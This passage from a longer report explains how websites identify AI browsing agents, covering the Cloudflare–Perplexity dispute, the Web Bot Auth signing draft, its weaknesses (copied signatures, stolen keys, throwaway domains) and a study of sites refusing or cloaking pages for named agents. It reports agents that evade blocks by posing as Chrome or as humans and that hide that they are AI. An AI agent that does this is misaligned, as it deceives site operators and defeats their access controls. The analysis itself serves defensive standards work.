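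Castle's 2025 test was much smaller but looked more closely at each agent. The company sent four agents to a page that records details of the visiting browser. Only OpenAI's identified itself, and it did so through a cryptographic signature in the request, while its user-agent string was that of ordinary Chrome. The other three were Browserbase's remote browser, the cloud agent Skyvern, and Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Castle could tell that each was automated, but the two cloud services gave a site no way to identify the company behind them. Castle attributes this to the sellers' fear that sites would block a recognisable agent, and sites do block some agents that identify themselves.

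### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of hiding its crawling. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, and set up robots.txt files that asked all bots to stay away. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the sites, it gave detailed answers about their content. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac, from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare estimated 3 to 6 million such requests a day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own name. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

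Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had counted other people's traffic. It said the 3 to 6 million requests came from Browserbase's service, which it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling, because the page is for a person who has just asked.

Castle's test lends some support to Perplexity's first point. If a site cannot tell Browserbase's traffic from other automated browsing, it cannot tell one Browserbase customer from another. This casts doubt on Cloudflare's estimate of the daily volume, which depended on recognising Perplexity's requests among those of many other clients. The experiment with new domains is harder to dispute, because nobody else had a reason to visit those sites and Perplexity's answers included their content.

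The second point is about whether robots.txt should apply to requests made for a user. Cloudflare had contrasted Perplexity with ChatGPT, which read the file in the same test and stopped. Four months later OpenAI dropped its commitment to follow the file for user requests, so the two companies' positions are now closer. Cloudflare's charge that Perplexity changed its name after being refused is more serious, because a site can't enforce rules about named visitors if a blocked visitor can come back identifying itself as Chrome. Amazon makes a similar complaint in its lawsuit against Perplexity over Comet's shopping on Amazon's site.

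### Why address lists cannot cover most agents

Address lists were designed for crawlers that run on a company's own servers. They also work fairly well for a hosted agent if the service publishes fixed addresses that only its own machines use.

Shared clouds make it harder to tell who sent a request. In a sample of Muse's traffic described by Abu-Fadel, the security company DataDome traced 99.3% of requests to cloud and content delivery networks. That helps a site guess that the visitor is automated, but many other customers use the same networks. HUMAN Security found one campaign that sent more than 7,000 requests a day to a blog about AI, using the names of Perplexity's, Mistral's and OpenAI's fetchers. The requests came from more than 10,000 addresses on a single content delivery network, apparently from small programs run by one of its customers. Blocking the whole network would have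 stopped them, but it would also have blocked any legitimate visitors using it.

A company's list of network addresses can't identify a local agent, because the agent uses the user's own connection. CHEQ, which sells detection of local agent traffic, describes a shift towards such agents in *The Cyborg Session*, partly because users hesitate to give their passwords to a remote browser and partly because a virtual machine for every session is expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a variant that runs inside a desktop app but keeps the user's own tabs and logins out of it. Anthropic could not publish its users' network addresses without exposing those users, and a list of every household that might run an agent would verify nothing.

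Residential proxies relay traffic through household internet connections. In Castle's test, Skyvern's requests came through American home and internet-provider addresses, some belonging to AT&T, although the browser appeared to be running on a server. A site can check such an address against every published list and learn only that it is on none of them. If the agent did damage, the address could lead an investigator to an uninvolved household.

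An agent company that rents its browsers from another company has little control over the IP addresses its traffic comes from, and the user-agent string is not a reliable alternative for identifying it. Cloudflare, which also rents out remote browsers under the name Browser Run, warns sites not to identify them by that string. It tells sites to check for headers that customers cannot alter and for a cryptographic signature on the request.

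## How does a signed request prove where an agent comes from?

A signature links a request to whoever holds the signing key, whichever network address the request comes from. If an agent company signs its requests, a website can therefore still recognise them when the company moves between clouds or shares one with strangers. Web Bot Auth is the draft internet standard for these signatures. Its current text is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it on 1 September 2026. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, which also sells tools that help websites handle bots.

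The draft adapts an existing standard, HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published in February 2024 as a general way to sign web traffic. It relies on public-key signatures, which use two matching keys. The owner signs with a private key and keeps it secret, while anyone can use the public key to check a signature but not to make one. A signature fits only the exact text that the owner signed, so the check fails if anyone changes a character. (The post in which Cloudflare introduced the method has the agent signing with its public key, which is a slip.)

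### From a key pair to a checked request

Suppose the woman buying a kettle uses an agent service at the made-up domain agents.example. The service generates a key pair. It keeps the private key where its agents can use it and lists the public key in its key directory, a file that every signer puts at the same path (`/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`). The file can hold several keys, each with a start and end date. To change keys, the service adds the new one and deletes the old one after it expires. Sites still recognise the service because they know it by the directory's address.

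When the agent opens the kettle shop's website, it chooses which parts of the request to sign, signs them, and adds three headers, which are lines of information at the top of a web request. A request for one kettle's page might look like this:

```
GET /kettles/steel HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (...) Chrome/...
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
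    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796464800; expires=1796465100;
    keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U";
    nonce="q7Vd0mXk2s9B"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:kR3v9Zt...:
```

The line breaks inside `Signature-Input` are only for readability. Meunier and Major publish this key for testing, so a real shop should refuse it.

| Part | What it does | Status in the draft |
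|---|---|---|
| `@authority` | Ties the signature to the target host, here shop.example | Required, unless the signer covers the full web address instead |
| `@method`, `@path` | Tie it to one kind of action (`GET` fetches a page) and one page | Recommended for a narrower signature |
| `signature-agent` | Puts the signer's own address under the signature, so nobody can swap in another | Required |
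| `created` | The time of signing in seconds since 1970, here 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 | Required |
| `expires` | The time after which the signature is void, here five minutes later | Required; 24 hours is the recommended maximum |
| `keyid` | A digest computed from the public key, which tells the shop which key to use | Required |
| `nonce` | A random value for one-time use, which lets the shop spot a repeat | Optional |
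| `tag` | Marks the signature as Web Bot Auth, since sites use signed requests for other purposes too | Required |

The label `sig1` links the three headers. Because the signature identifies the agent's company, the agent can still name Chrome in its user-agent string, which it may need to do for pages to display properly.

The agent does not sign the request as a whole. It writes out a short text with one line for each covered part, such as the host and its value, and a last line with the times, the key digest and the other parameters. It signs that text. The shop never receives the text itself and has to rebuild it from the request that arrived:

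1. The shop reads agents.example from the `Signature-Agent` header. At this point the name is only a claim, like a user-agent string, and the shop must not base any decision on it.
2. It looks for a stored key that it has already fetched from that address. If it has none, it fetches the key directory over an encrypted connection, and it must not follow a redirect to some other address.
3. It picks the key whose digest matches `keyid`.
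4. It rebuilds the text, checks the signature against the key and checks the times.

The shop can keep the directory for as long as the service allows (a day, in the draft's example), so it doesn't have to fetch it on every visit. Because a stranger chose the file's address, Meunier and Major advise the shop to limit the file's size and the waiting time and to refuse addresses inside its own network. A content delivery network can do all of this for the shop and pass on the result.

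In step 2, the shop has to look up the key and the address as a pair. Otherwise an impostor could publish a key at its own address, wait for the shop to store it, and then sign a request with that key while naming OpenAI's address. If the shop searched its stored keys by digest alone, it would find a match and record a visit from OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't notice, because the shop would never have contacted its directory.

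When a shop checks a signature, it may find it valid, find it invalid, or be unable to decide, for example because the directory is down. Meunier and Major want sites to keep undecided cases separate from invalid ones, because a server failure at an agent company doesn't show whether its agents are honest.

### What stops someone from copying a signature

Anyone who sees a signed request can copy its headers. Encryption hides the request from most outsiders, but the shop and its content delivery network see it, and so does anyone who later gets hold of their logs.

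The target host in the signed text is the most important protection, because the shop is the party best placed to copy the signature. A dishonest shop cannot use the copy to pose as the agent service at a bank, since the bank would rebuild the text with its own name and the check would fail. The expiry time, five minutes in Cloudflare's sample code, limits how long a copy works at the original shop.

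The signed parts of a request determine what a copied signature can be used for before it expires. The draft lets a signer cover only the host and the signer's own address. A copy of such a signature works for any page and any action on the same site, as Meunier and Major acknowledge. Covering the method and the path limits a copy to repeating one action on one page. The signer can also cover the full web address, including any search terms, but the check then fails if a machine along the way reorders those terms.

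None of these options protects the body of the request, which carries the contents of an order form. To protect the body, the agent has to add a digest of it and sign the digest too. The draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and an agent would have to hold each outgoing body in full before sending it. Without the digest, a relay that handles the decrypted kettle order could change the delivery address or the quantity and leave the signature valid. The shop also could not use the signature later to show what the agent had ordered.

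A nonce could stop reuse entirely, but only if the shop stores every nonce until the signature that contains it expires. A large site would have to share those records instantly across all its servers. The draft therefore lets each site decide whether to require nonces. A site that wants one can refuse an unsigned request and say in its reply what the signature should cover, including a nonce.

This looseness dates back to at least April 2025, when the engineer Dennis Jackson asked on the group's mailing list whether every request needed a fresh signature. Meunier (2025) agreed that encryption reduced the risk of impersonation and said the nonce was optional. Reusing one signature also saves bytes, because a connection can compress a repeated header but not one that changes each time. Even so, the current draft advises against using one signature for many requests. The signatures in its test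 examples cover only the host and the signer's address and remain valid for a hundred years, and Meunier and Major warn readers not to copy them.

A signature that covers only the required minimum is probably enough for a site that just wants to count or limit a company's visits. A shop that expects to rely on its logs in a dispute also needs the signature to cover the method, the path and the body's digest, and it may have to ask for them.

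### The Signature Agent Card and the registry

A key directory contains little besides keys, but a shop with a complaint also needs to know what the agent is for and whom to contact. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a second file for this information, the Signature Agent Card. Guerreiro works for Cloudflare and Kirazci for Amazon. The latest version is dated 27 October 2026, and the working group has not adopted it.

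The card can give the agent's name, a web page about it, contact addresses and the location of its keys. It can also give the user-agent string to expect, the name the agent looks for in robots.txt and whether it claims to obey that file. If the card doesn't say whether the agent obeys robots.txt, sites should assume that the agent doesn't. The card can also state the agent's purpose, whether it visits at users' request or on the company's own schedule, how many requests to expect, and where to find its list of network addresses. Almost every entry is optional, so a valid card may contain only a name.

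The card's contact address would help most with attribution. It would have made little difference to Hugging Face, which was already in contact with OpenAI, but it would at least give a small shop without such a contact a way to reach an agent company.

Nobody verifies the card's entries, and Guerreiro and colleagues tell sites not to treat them as evidence of how the agent behaves. A valid card shows only that whoever controls its web address published it, so an agent that collects prices for a competitor can describe its purpose as "search".

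The registry is a text file with one entry per line, usually the address of a card or a key directory. Anyone can publish one on a code-sharing site or a file server, and can restrict it to approved readers. A site that trusts whoever runs a registry can load all its entries and recognise those signers from their first visit. The proposal sets no test for being listed, so the reliability of a listing depends on how careful the person who keeps the list is. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that malicious actors may enter properties that are not theirs.

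Much of the proposal is unfinished. The privacy section is mostly a placeholder, and the formats for purpose and request rate are undecided. The two drafts also disagree on whether a signer can point directly to a card in the `Signature-Agent` header. Guerreiro and colleagues write that the main draft does not yet allow this, but its September 2026 version defines a way to do it.

### What a valid signature proves

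If the check succeeds, the shop knows that the server that answers for agents.example listed this public key when the shop fetched the key directory. It also knows that someone who held the matching private key signed the covered parts of this request, for this shop, with these times.

This is stronger evidence than an address check, because a stranger who rents a server in the same cloud cannot imitate it. It also identifies the agent company when the browser belongs to someone else. In one of the draft's examples, a person called Alice has an agent that uses a remote browser. The agent and the browser company each sign the request, and the browser's signature covers the agent's. The site learns that the browser forwarded a request that carried the agent's signature, though not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it. (The example leaves out the expiry time that the draft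 requires.)

The signature does not identify the owner of agents.example, who could be a large company or one person with a rented server. It also does not reveal which customer gave the order, a question the working group has ruled out of scope. In *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), slides for the group's founding session, a member of Google's anti-abuse staff wrote that mixing many users' traffic makes abuse much harder to fight. A valid signature also does not prove that the agent's purpose is honest or that the user agreed to the action. If the agent misread the woman's instruction and ordered forty kettles, the signature would still be valid.

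A key file implies that a domain's operator vouches for the keys only if it is in the standard key directory, at a reserved path on that domain. The draft also lets a signer point to a key file at any other web address. The encrypted connection confirms which host served the file, but on a site where many people can post files, the host may have nothing to do with the signer. For example, a key file in a folder on a code-sharing site identifies only the folder.

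Anyone can copy another company's public key into their own directory. Jonathan Hoyland, an engineer, raised this as an impersonation risk at the working group's November 2025 meeting, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The copier gains little under the current rules, because it cannot sign anything without the private key, and the signature on the real owner's requests covers the owner's address. The draft also recommends that a directory sign its contents with each key it lists, which someone who had only copied a key could not do.

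A shop that wants to use a signature as evidence months later must keep the parts of the request that the signature covers and all three headers, in addition to its usual log line. It also needs a copy of the key, because the agent service will delete old keys from its directory. An outside expert can then repeat the check. Meunier and Major forbid signatures that rely on a secret shared with the site, partly because a site that knew the secret could have forged the signature.

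The expert would still have to take the shop's word that agents.example had published that key on that day. A saved copy of a signed directory would not prove this, because its signatures are made with the same keys it lists. The encrypted connection ties the directory to the domain, but it leaves no proof that a third party can check afterwards. A registry or content delivery network that fetched the same directory at the time could confirm the shop's account.

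### A stolen key, a throwaway domain and no signature at all

Someone who steals the private key can sign requests as the agent service from anywhere, and every site will accept them. The thief only has to get into a server that holds the key, not break any cryptography.

The draft has no way to revoke a key. If a key is stolen, the service can delete it from its directory, but each site will keep accepting it until the site's stored copy of the directory expires. With the storage time in the draft's example, that could take a day, plus the time the service took to notice the theft. Meunier and Major add that only the signatures' expiry times can take effect sooner. Expiry helps against signatures that someone has already copied, but a thief with the key can keep signing new ones.

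A site can make up for some of this by still checking network addresses, as Meunier and Major suggest for the early years. A valid signature from a machine outside the service's published list would be a reason to investigate. The service can also compare a suspicious request with its records of what its agents sent. If it has no record of the request, either the key has leaked or the records are incomplete.

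Registering a throwaway domain is an easier way to get a valid signature. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key there and sign requests that pass every check. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. They write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests", and that a signer can abandon one address and set up another. Blocking a signer by name therefore works only if the signer would lose something by abandoning that name. A site that accepts every valid signature lets in anyone willing to register a domain, so the sensible policy is to treat a valid signature from an unknown domain much like an unsigned request until the site knows more about the signer. The domain also gives an investigator another lead, since its registrar may have a payment record or a contact address, though both could be false.

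Most requests carry no signature, so a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated or has anything to hide. Meunier and Major say this explicitly and add that their draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned visitors differently.

If a company has promised to sign every request from a particular agent, an unsigned request under that agent's name is probably fake. If OpenAI had been signing the real ChatGPT-User requests and had said so, the missing signatures would have exposed the fake ones from Microsoft's cloud.

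Signing also works poorly for agents that run on a user's own computer. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to one person, because every site that person's agent visited could use it to track them. A local agent on the woman's computer would therefore need a key shared with other users. But a key that ships with software on thousands of home computers will not stay secret for long, and anyone who extracted it could sign as the company. Hosted agents don't have this problem, since the company's servers can hold the key.

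### From two drafts in April 2025 to adoption

Meunier announced the first two drafts, one describing the key directory and the other the signing method, on a mailing list on 15 April 2025. He and his colleagues had built a working demonstration with a browser extension as the agent.

The IETF considered several other approaches, and Cloudflare initially promoted two at once. The second was client certificates in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Normally only the website presents a certificate to prove its identity. Under mutual TLS, or mTLS, the visitor presents one too. Companies have long used mTLS to protect internal systems. But if a public website asks every visitor for a certificate, people whose browsers have none get an error message they can neither understand nor skip. Cloudflare proposed that agents announce at the start of a connection that they have a certificate,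 so that sites would ask only agents for one.

Cloudflare prioritized signatures because the standard already existed, several programs supported it, and websites find it easier to change how they handle requests than how they handle encryption. Signatures also pass through a content delivery network intact because they are part of the request. Certificates use less bandwidth because the agent proves its identity once per connection instead of with every request. Brian Campbell argued for certificates on grounds of efficiency at the November 2025 meeting. A certificate would not have given a site more information about the operator, since Cloudflare expected both methods to have the same difficulties with finding and managing keys.

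Jackson had also asked about DPoP, a method from the OAuth family of login standards that ties a login token to a key. Meunier replied that it could work too, but he preferred signatures for a first attempt because nobody yet knew which parts of a request agents would need to sign, and the signature standard could already handle any of them. *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) has since described other ways to deliver the key. In one, the request itself contains the public key, so a site could tell that the same key holder had returned without learning the holder's name.

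The working group formed on 23 October 2025. Its charter, in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), covers search and training crawlers, web archives, and agents that act for users. It excludes bots' reputations and techniques for telling non-participating bots from people.

At the next meeting, on 4 November in Montreal, several experienced members asked what problem the signature drafts were meant to solve, and the chairs dropped the planned presentations to go back over the background. Eric Rescorla wanted to preserve anonymous browsing and thought the real task was to protect sites from heavy traffic. Daniel Gillmor described a bot for Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could show it different prices. He also feared that signatures would mainly give well-resourced companies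 easier access, while sites would still have to deal with hidden bots as before. Alissa Cooper doubted that a bot's identity was a good guide to its behaviour.

The draft's wording on unsigned requests partly answers these objections, but the IETF cannot control sites' policies through a technical standard. If enough large agent companies sign their requests, a site may start to turn away unsigned automated visitors, and the Consumer Reports bot would then have to either identify itself or pose as a person.

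The group then went back to the question of use cases. Mark Nottingham wrote a draft on them, which the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page dates to 6 December 2025. The agenda for a 2026 interim meeting (IETF, 2026) set aside time for use cases and rival proposals. The main rival, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), is meant to let sites limit automated traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. That would suit a site that only needs to control its load, but by design it would give a victim nothing to trace. The agenda for the July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026) gave the two proposals forty minutes each.

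By August, Meunier and Major had merged the two original drafts into one and changed how sites identify a signer. Sites now use the web address of the signer's keys, and fall back on the key itself only when they cannot establish the address. The working group's version followed on 1 September, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The draft allows sites to accept an older form of the `Signature-Agent` header, which some agents still send. The group's charter had called for finished specifications to go forward for approval by April 2026, five months before the group adopted this draft.

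## Who signs or declares their agents, and why do others stay unnamed?

Signing is voluntary, and by late 2026 only a few companies did it, some for only a small part of their traffic. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) compiles public information about 30 prominent agents, of which only OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests. Seven had a published, stable user-agent string and a list of network addresses, so a site could check their names. Six used a browser's name, such as Chrome, and connected from home or local addresses, which made their traffic resemble a person's. At least 17 fitted neither description.

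For 21 of the 30 agents, the developers did not document telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Companies that sell agents to businesses usually leave that disclosure to the customer. These figures are based on documentation, so they would miss an agent that identifies itself without its developer mentioning it. But some developers want their agents to pass as people. Browser Use, which makes software for running agents in a browser, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

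### Companies that sign

The Index describes 2025, and more companies sign now. Cloudflare's first group of recognised signers, which Lee announced in August 2025, included ChatGPT agent, Goose, and the remote-browser companies Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Amazon has since added signatures to AgentCore Browser, a remote browser that developers rent for their agents. *Web Bot Auth directory*, a guide from the website-audit company Lumar, lists AgentCore Browser as signing by default.

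Amazon started with a single key for the whole service, so a site could not tell Amazon's customers apart. Amazon plans to give each customer a separate key, according to Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025). A site could then tell agent developers apart, but still not the users of a single developer.

Google introduced the name Google-Agent in March 2026 for agents running on its own machines, and on 4 May it published instructions for checking their signatures. It signs only some of their requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that the standard may still change and that sites have built systems around names and addresses for decades, and it advises sites to keep using those checks. Rijo (2026) reported in *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says* that the partial rollout was still under way on 31 October. Until it ends,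 a missing signature on a Google-Agent request is not a sign of an impostor.

Meta began signing a small share of requests from its Muse agent and its search crawler without announcing it. DataDome noticed the signatures around 12 October, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

### Who checks signatures, and how many requests carry one

Far more websites can check signatures than receive many of them, because their content delivery network or host does the checking. Cloudflare, Akamai and Vercel, a web-hosting company, all check signatures, according to Lumar. Google says major bot-detection services and firewalls support the protocol. The evidence that Amazon's firewall supports it is weaker. NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes*, a vendor's blog post, lists it among the services that probably do.

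A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a site will admit an agent. Cloudflare signs the requests of its own remote browser but always gives them a bot score of 1, which means the traffic is certainly automated. Each site then decides how to treat it, so a signature makes an agent easier to block as well as to admit.

No company seems to have published the share of all agent traffic that is signed, but the available evidence suggests it is small. Google and Meta sign only part of their traffic, and Lumar calls the signing protocol "still niche on the open web". On the websites that Known Agents monitors, AI agents that operate a real browser under a recognisable name make up only a fraction of a percent of bot visits, and most of the rest come from crawlers. The figure doesn't show whether there are few agents or whether few of them identify themselves.

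### How websites treat a named agent

An agent that gives its name may lose access to pages that a person can read. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often this happens and also looked for cloaking, the practice of showing an automated visitor a different page from the one people see. A person who reads only the agent's summary cannot notice cloaking.

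The sample came from a public ranking of the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2026. Many of these domains did not serve ordinary web pages or refused even Chrome, and some were duplicates, such as the 137 country domains of one search engine. Removing them left 4,705 sites, and the percentages below are shares of those sites.

For each page, the researchers' software sent 18 requests in random order over about a minute, three as Chrome and 15 as other clients. It kept the network address and the opening of the encrypted connection the same, so almost the only difference the site could react to was the client's name. Chen and colleagues counted a refusal only if all three Chrome requests had succeeded. They counted a page as altered only if it differed from Chrome's copies by more than those copies normally differed from one another. Without this allowance, changing headlines and advertisements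 would have made 7.2% of sites seem to alter their pages for Chrome itself. The allowance cut that rate to 0.9%.

The client that called itself ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. The results for other names were:

| Name in the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, an ordinary browser | 0.5% | 1.3% |
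| A research bot with an unfamiliar name | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| python-requests, a common scripting tool | 23.1% | 2.6% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |

Sites refused a fake Googlebot about as often as a fake ChatGPT-User, so most were not singling out AI. Refusal rates depended heavily on the site's content delivery network. Sites behind Akamai refused ChatGPT-User 45% of the time and the unfamiliar research bot 32% of the time, which suggests they distrust bots in general. Sites behind Cloudflare refused ChatGPT-User 27% of the time but the research bot only 0.9% of the time, which suggests a rule that targets AI names. Together the two networks served 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals.

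In 88% of the cases where a site refused a fetcher, the site's robots.txt file did not disallow that fetcher, so an agent could rarely have predicted a refusal by reading the file.

Altered pages were much less common, and many of the changes also appeared for the unfamiliar research bot, but a few were aimed at AI. One major news publisher gave every AI crawler and fetcher a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which it did not show to browsers or Googlebot. So an agent that gives its name can also bring its user an advertisement that the user would not have seen in a browser.

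### What the study says about honesty

The researchers could not send requests from an AI company's own addresses, so a site that checked the address would have taken them for impostors. For comparison, they had Anthropic's real fetcher request 326 pages through Anthropic's own product. Sites had refused the researchers' copy of Claude-User on 180 of these pages. The real fetcher retrieved 77% of those 180 and declined another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out. Sites blocked it on only 2%.

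Giving its name therefore seems to do Anthropic little harm. The address probably explains most of the difference, although the real fetcher also ran different software from the researchers' copy. The researchers did not test any other company's fetcher.

A client that uses a well-known AI name without proof can reach more sites by claiming to be an ordinary browser. When the researchers' simple client called itself Chrome instead, 61% of the refusals it had received under AI names disappeared. The remaining refusals apparently had another cause, such as the lack of a full browser. An agent that clicks and buys usually has a full browser, so its name matters more. In a smaller test with a full browser, 19.3% of sites refused it under the name ChatGPT-User but served it under the name Chrome.

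Chen and colleagues conclude that an honest declaration becomes a reason for refusal. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because anyone other than OpenAI who uses the name ChatGPT-User is not making an honest declaration. Sites have good reason to refuse such requests, since many false ones use that name. An honest small developer would use its own name, so the closest comparison is the unfamiliar research bot. Its refusal rate was 5.7%, about eleven times Firefox's but only about a quarter of ChatGPT-User's. A name that clearly identified the visitor as an AI agent might be refused more often, but the study did not test one.

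The study did not test signatures. Chen and colleagues recommend them because a signature would let any operator prove its name without owning a range of IP addresses. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one company's address list, and sites may not trust a signature from an unknown domain as much. The requests, all made within one week, only fetched pages, so the results don't show how sites treat an agent that signs in, fills in a form or pays.

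### Who gains from being recognised

Large agent services have the most to gain from signing, because sites already know their names and are more likely to trust their keys. Payment is another reason to sign. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard have each developed a scheme that uses Web Bot Auth to help shops recognise approved shopping agents. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, lets signed requests qualify for higher rate limits and certain actions, according to CHEQ.

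A site that recognizes an agent can also turn it away, charge it or show it advertisements. In the cloaking study, about 4% of the refusals of requests made under AI names were requests for payment. A shop that wants to keep agents out, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over Comet, can do so easily only if they identify themselves. A large service therefore has reason to sign where shops welcome its agents and to hesitate where they don't.

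A small developer can easily sign its agent's requests, since it needs only a domain and a key, but few sites have any reason to trust that domain. The developer can rent a signed remote browser, which may get its agent into more sites, but those sites will then see the browser company's name. It can also present the agent as Chrome and avoid the question of trust. Under the developer's own name, the agent might have little trouble at sites behind Cloudflare and a great deal at sites behind Akamai, so a developer whose users expect the agent to work everywhere may not use its own name.

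Scrapers, which collect web pages in bulk, have less reason to identify themselves. Their requests cost a site money, and they often collect prices or articles that the owner does not want to give away. A shop may mislead even a scraper with a good purpose, such as the Consumer Reports price checker, once it recognises it. A scraper that can pose as Chrome gains nothing from signing its requests unless the site offers something in return, such as a licence or paid access.

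Criminals want access without leaving a trail. On most sites they can get it by using a false browser name, and borrowing an AI agent's name helps on sites that admit agents by name. Signatures would make borrowed names less useful, but a criminal could still open an account with a reputable agent service, perhaps with someone else's details, and send its agent to the target. The signature would then be genuine, and the site might treat the agent better than the criminal's own software. The victim would be better off than with an unsigned visit, because there would be a company with an account to examine.

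Sites could change these incentives by making agents prove who operates them before important actions. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, recommends checking the operator's signature and turning away unsigned agents. It also recommends spending caps, fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the result. These measures apply even to agents in the customer's own browser, which a signature check would miss.

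### Who decides which signers to trust

Because a valid signature can come from any domain, somebody has to decide which signers to trust. Sites that use a content delivery network can leave that decision to the network, and critics object to the power this gives a few companies, especially Cloudflare.

In Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Balázs Nemethi accepts that signatures are the right tool but criticises the programme Cloudflare has built around them. To join Cloudflare's lists of verified bots and signed agents, an agent's developer must apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic. Cloudflare removes an entry if its traffic dries up and restores it when the traffic returns. Nemethi grants that this keeps the list useful to Cloudflare's customers, but it puts new and specialised agents at a disadvantage because a small developer's agent may well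 be quiet for weeks.

Other critics object to Cloudflare's control over access more generally. In July 2025 Tech Policy Press published a complaint that Cloudflare's one-click block on AI bots had replaced an open convention, robots.txt, with a private company's network. Bright Data's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* accuses Cloudflare of trying to become a toll booth for public information. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Bright Data sells web data collection and Cloudflare sells blocks.

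Cloudflare answers that site owners can choose whom to trust, because the registry format is open to anyone and a site can load several registries at once. It has published its own list in this format and a demonstration for Caddy, a web server that works without Cloudflare's network. In its August 2026 plan for an open agentic internet, Cloudflare repeated that anyone can implement the standards it builds on and described itself as "one option, not the whole stack".

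This is a good answer to the charge that the protocol itself locks sites in. A site can check a signature without Cloudflare, and the IETF's working group can change the draft, although its two editors work for Cloudflare and Google. This is a weaker answer to the complaint about defaults. Many small shops use a content delivery network to avoid this kind of work, and few are likely to compile a registry. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default treated AI search, agent use and model training separately for new customers, FutureCIO (2026) reported. That choice affects every new customer who leaves the settings alone. Many refusals appear in no robots.txt file, which suggests that sites' stated policies already differ from their networks' rules.

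There are also arguments in Cloudflare's favor. Akamai and Cloudflare have different refusal patterns, which shows that no single company sets the rules for the web. Cloudflare's curated list can also help someone trace an operator, because a verified bot must have a contact method. Small companies can get onto the list, which includes Known Agents' bot with its own key directory.

In November 2026 Cloudflare announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take its proposals on agent identity to standards bodies. Rijo reported that Cloudflare did not name the members, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include rival networks or small agent developers.

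## Can a site hold one user of a shared agent accountable without learning who it is?

A shop that receives a signed request learns which agent service sent it, but not which customer gave the instruction. Suppose a man uses the same service as the woman buying a kettle, and has his agent open many accounts at the kettle shop to collect its new-customer voucher each time. The shop can block every request the service signs, which also shuts out the woman and everyone else who shops through the service, or it can keep paying for his vouchers.

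Offices and VPNs have long caused a milder version of this problem by putting many people behind one network address. Cloudflare describes how a site that recognises a shared address can raise the rate limit for that address, for example from 10 to 100 requests a second. This keeps the load manageable but doesn't help the site find the one visitor who is cheating.

### The Intermediation Principle

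Becker's position paper for Cloudflare starts from what the company calls the Intermediation Principle, under which the business relationship between a site and its users, and each party's responsibility for security, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". Rijo explains that sites would need ways to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent, as if that user had visited directly. Sites would also need to recognise the agent and its service, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things in parallel.

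The paper lists 14 problems that agents cause for sites, including disputed purchases, abused passwords and articles read without anyone seeing an ad. It treats user identification as a matter of degree, with a four-level scale. Its proposals are for hosted agents, and it deals with local ones separately.

The principle is reasonable for customers with accounts, since a shop that could suspend an account before should still be able to when an agent is using it. It is harder to apply to people who only read. Someone reading in an ordinary browser leaves an IP address and a fingerprint but no name, so an even-handed rule would entitle the site to no more than that when an agent opens the pages. Some people also choose an intermediary to be harder to recognise. Cloudflare counts VPNs among the older intermediaries, and using one would be pointless if sites still learned everything a direct visit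 reveals.

Cloudflare wants to use its Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to develop open standards that let an agent prove who it is and whom it works for. For now, it offers its own customers tools for seeing and managing visits by personal agents, which it announced in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). According to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), a site can now see how many requests each agent sends and allow it, block it, or block it only on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare described passing on information about the user as a later goal that needs privacy-aware ways to transmit context, judge reputation and establish accountability.

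### What a Hashed User ID hides, and from whom

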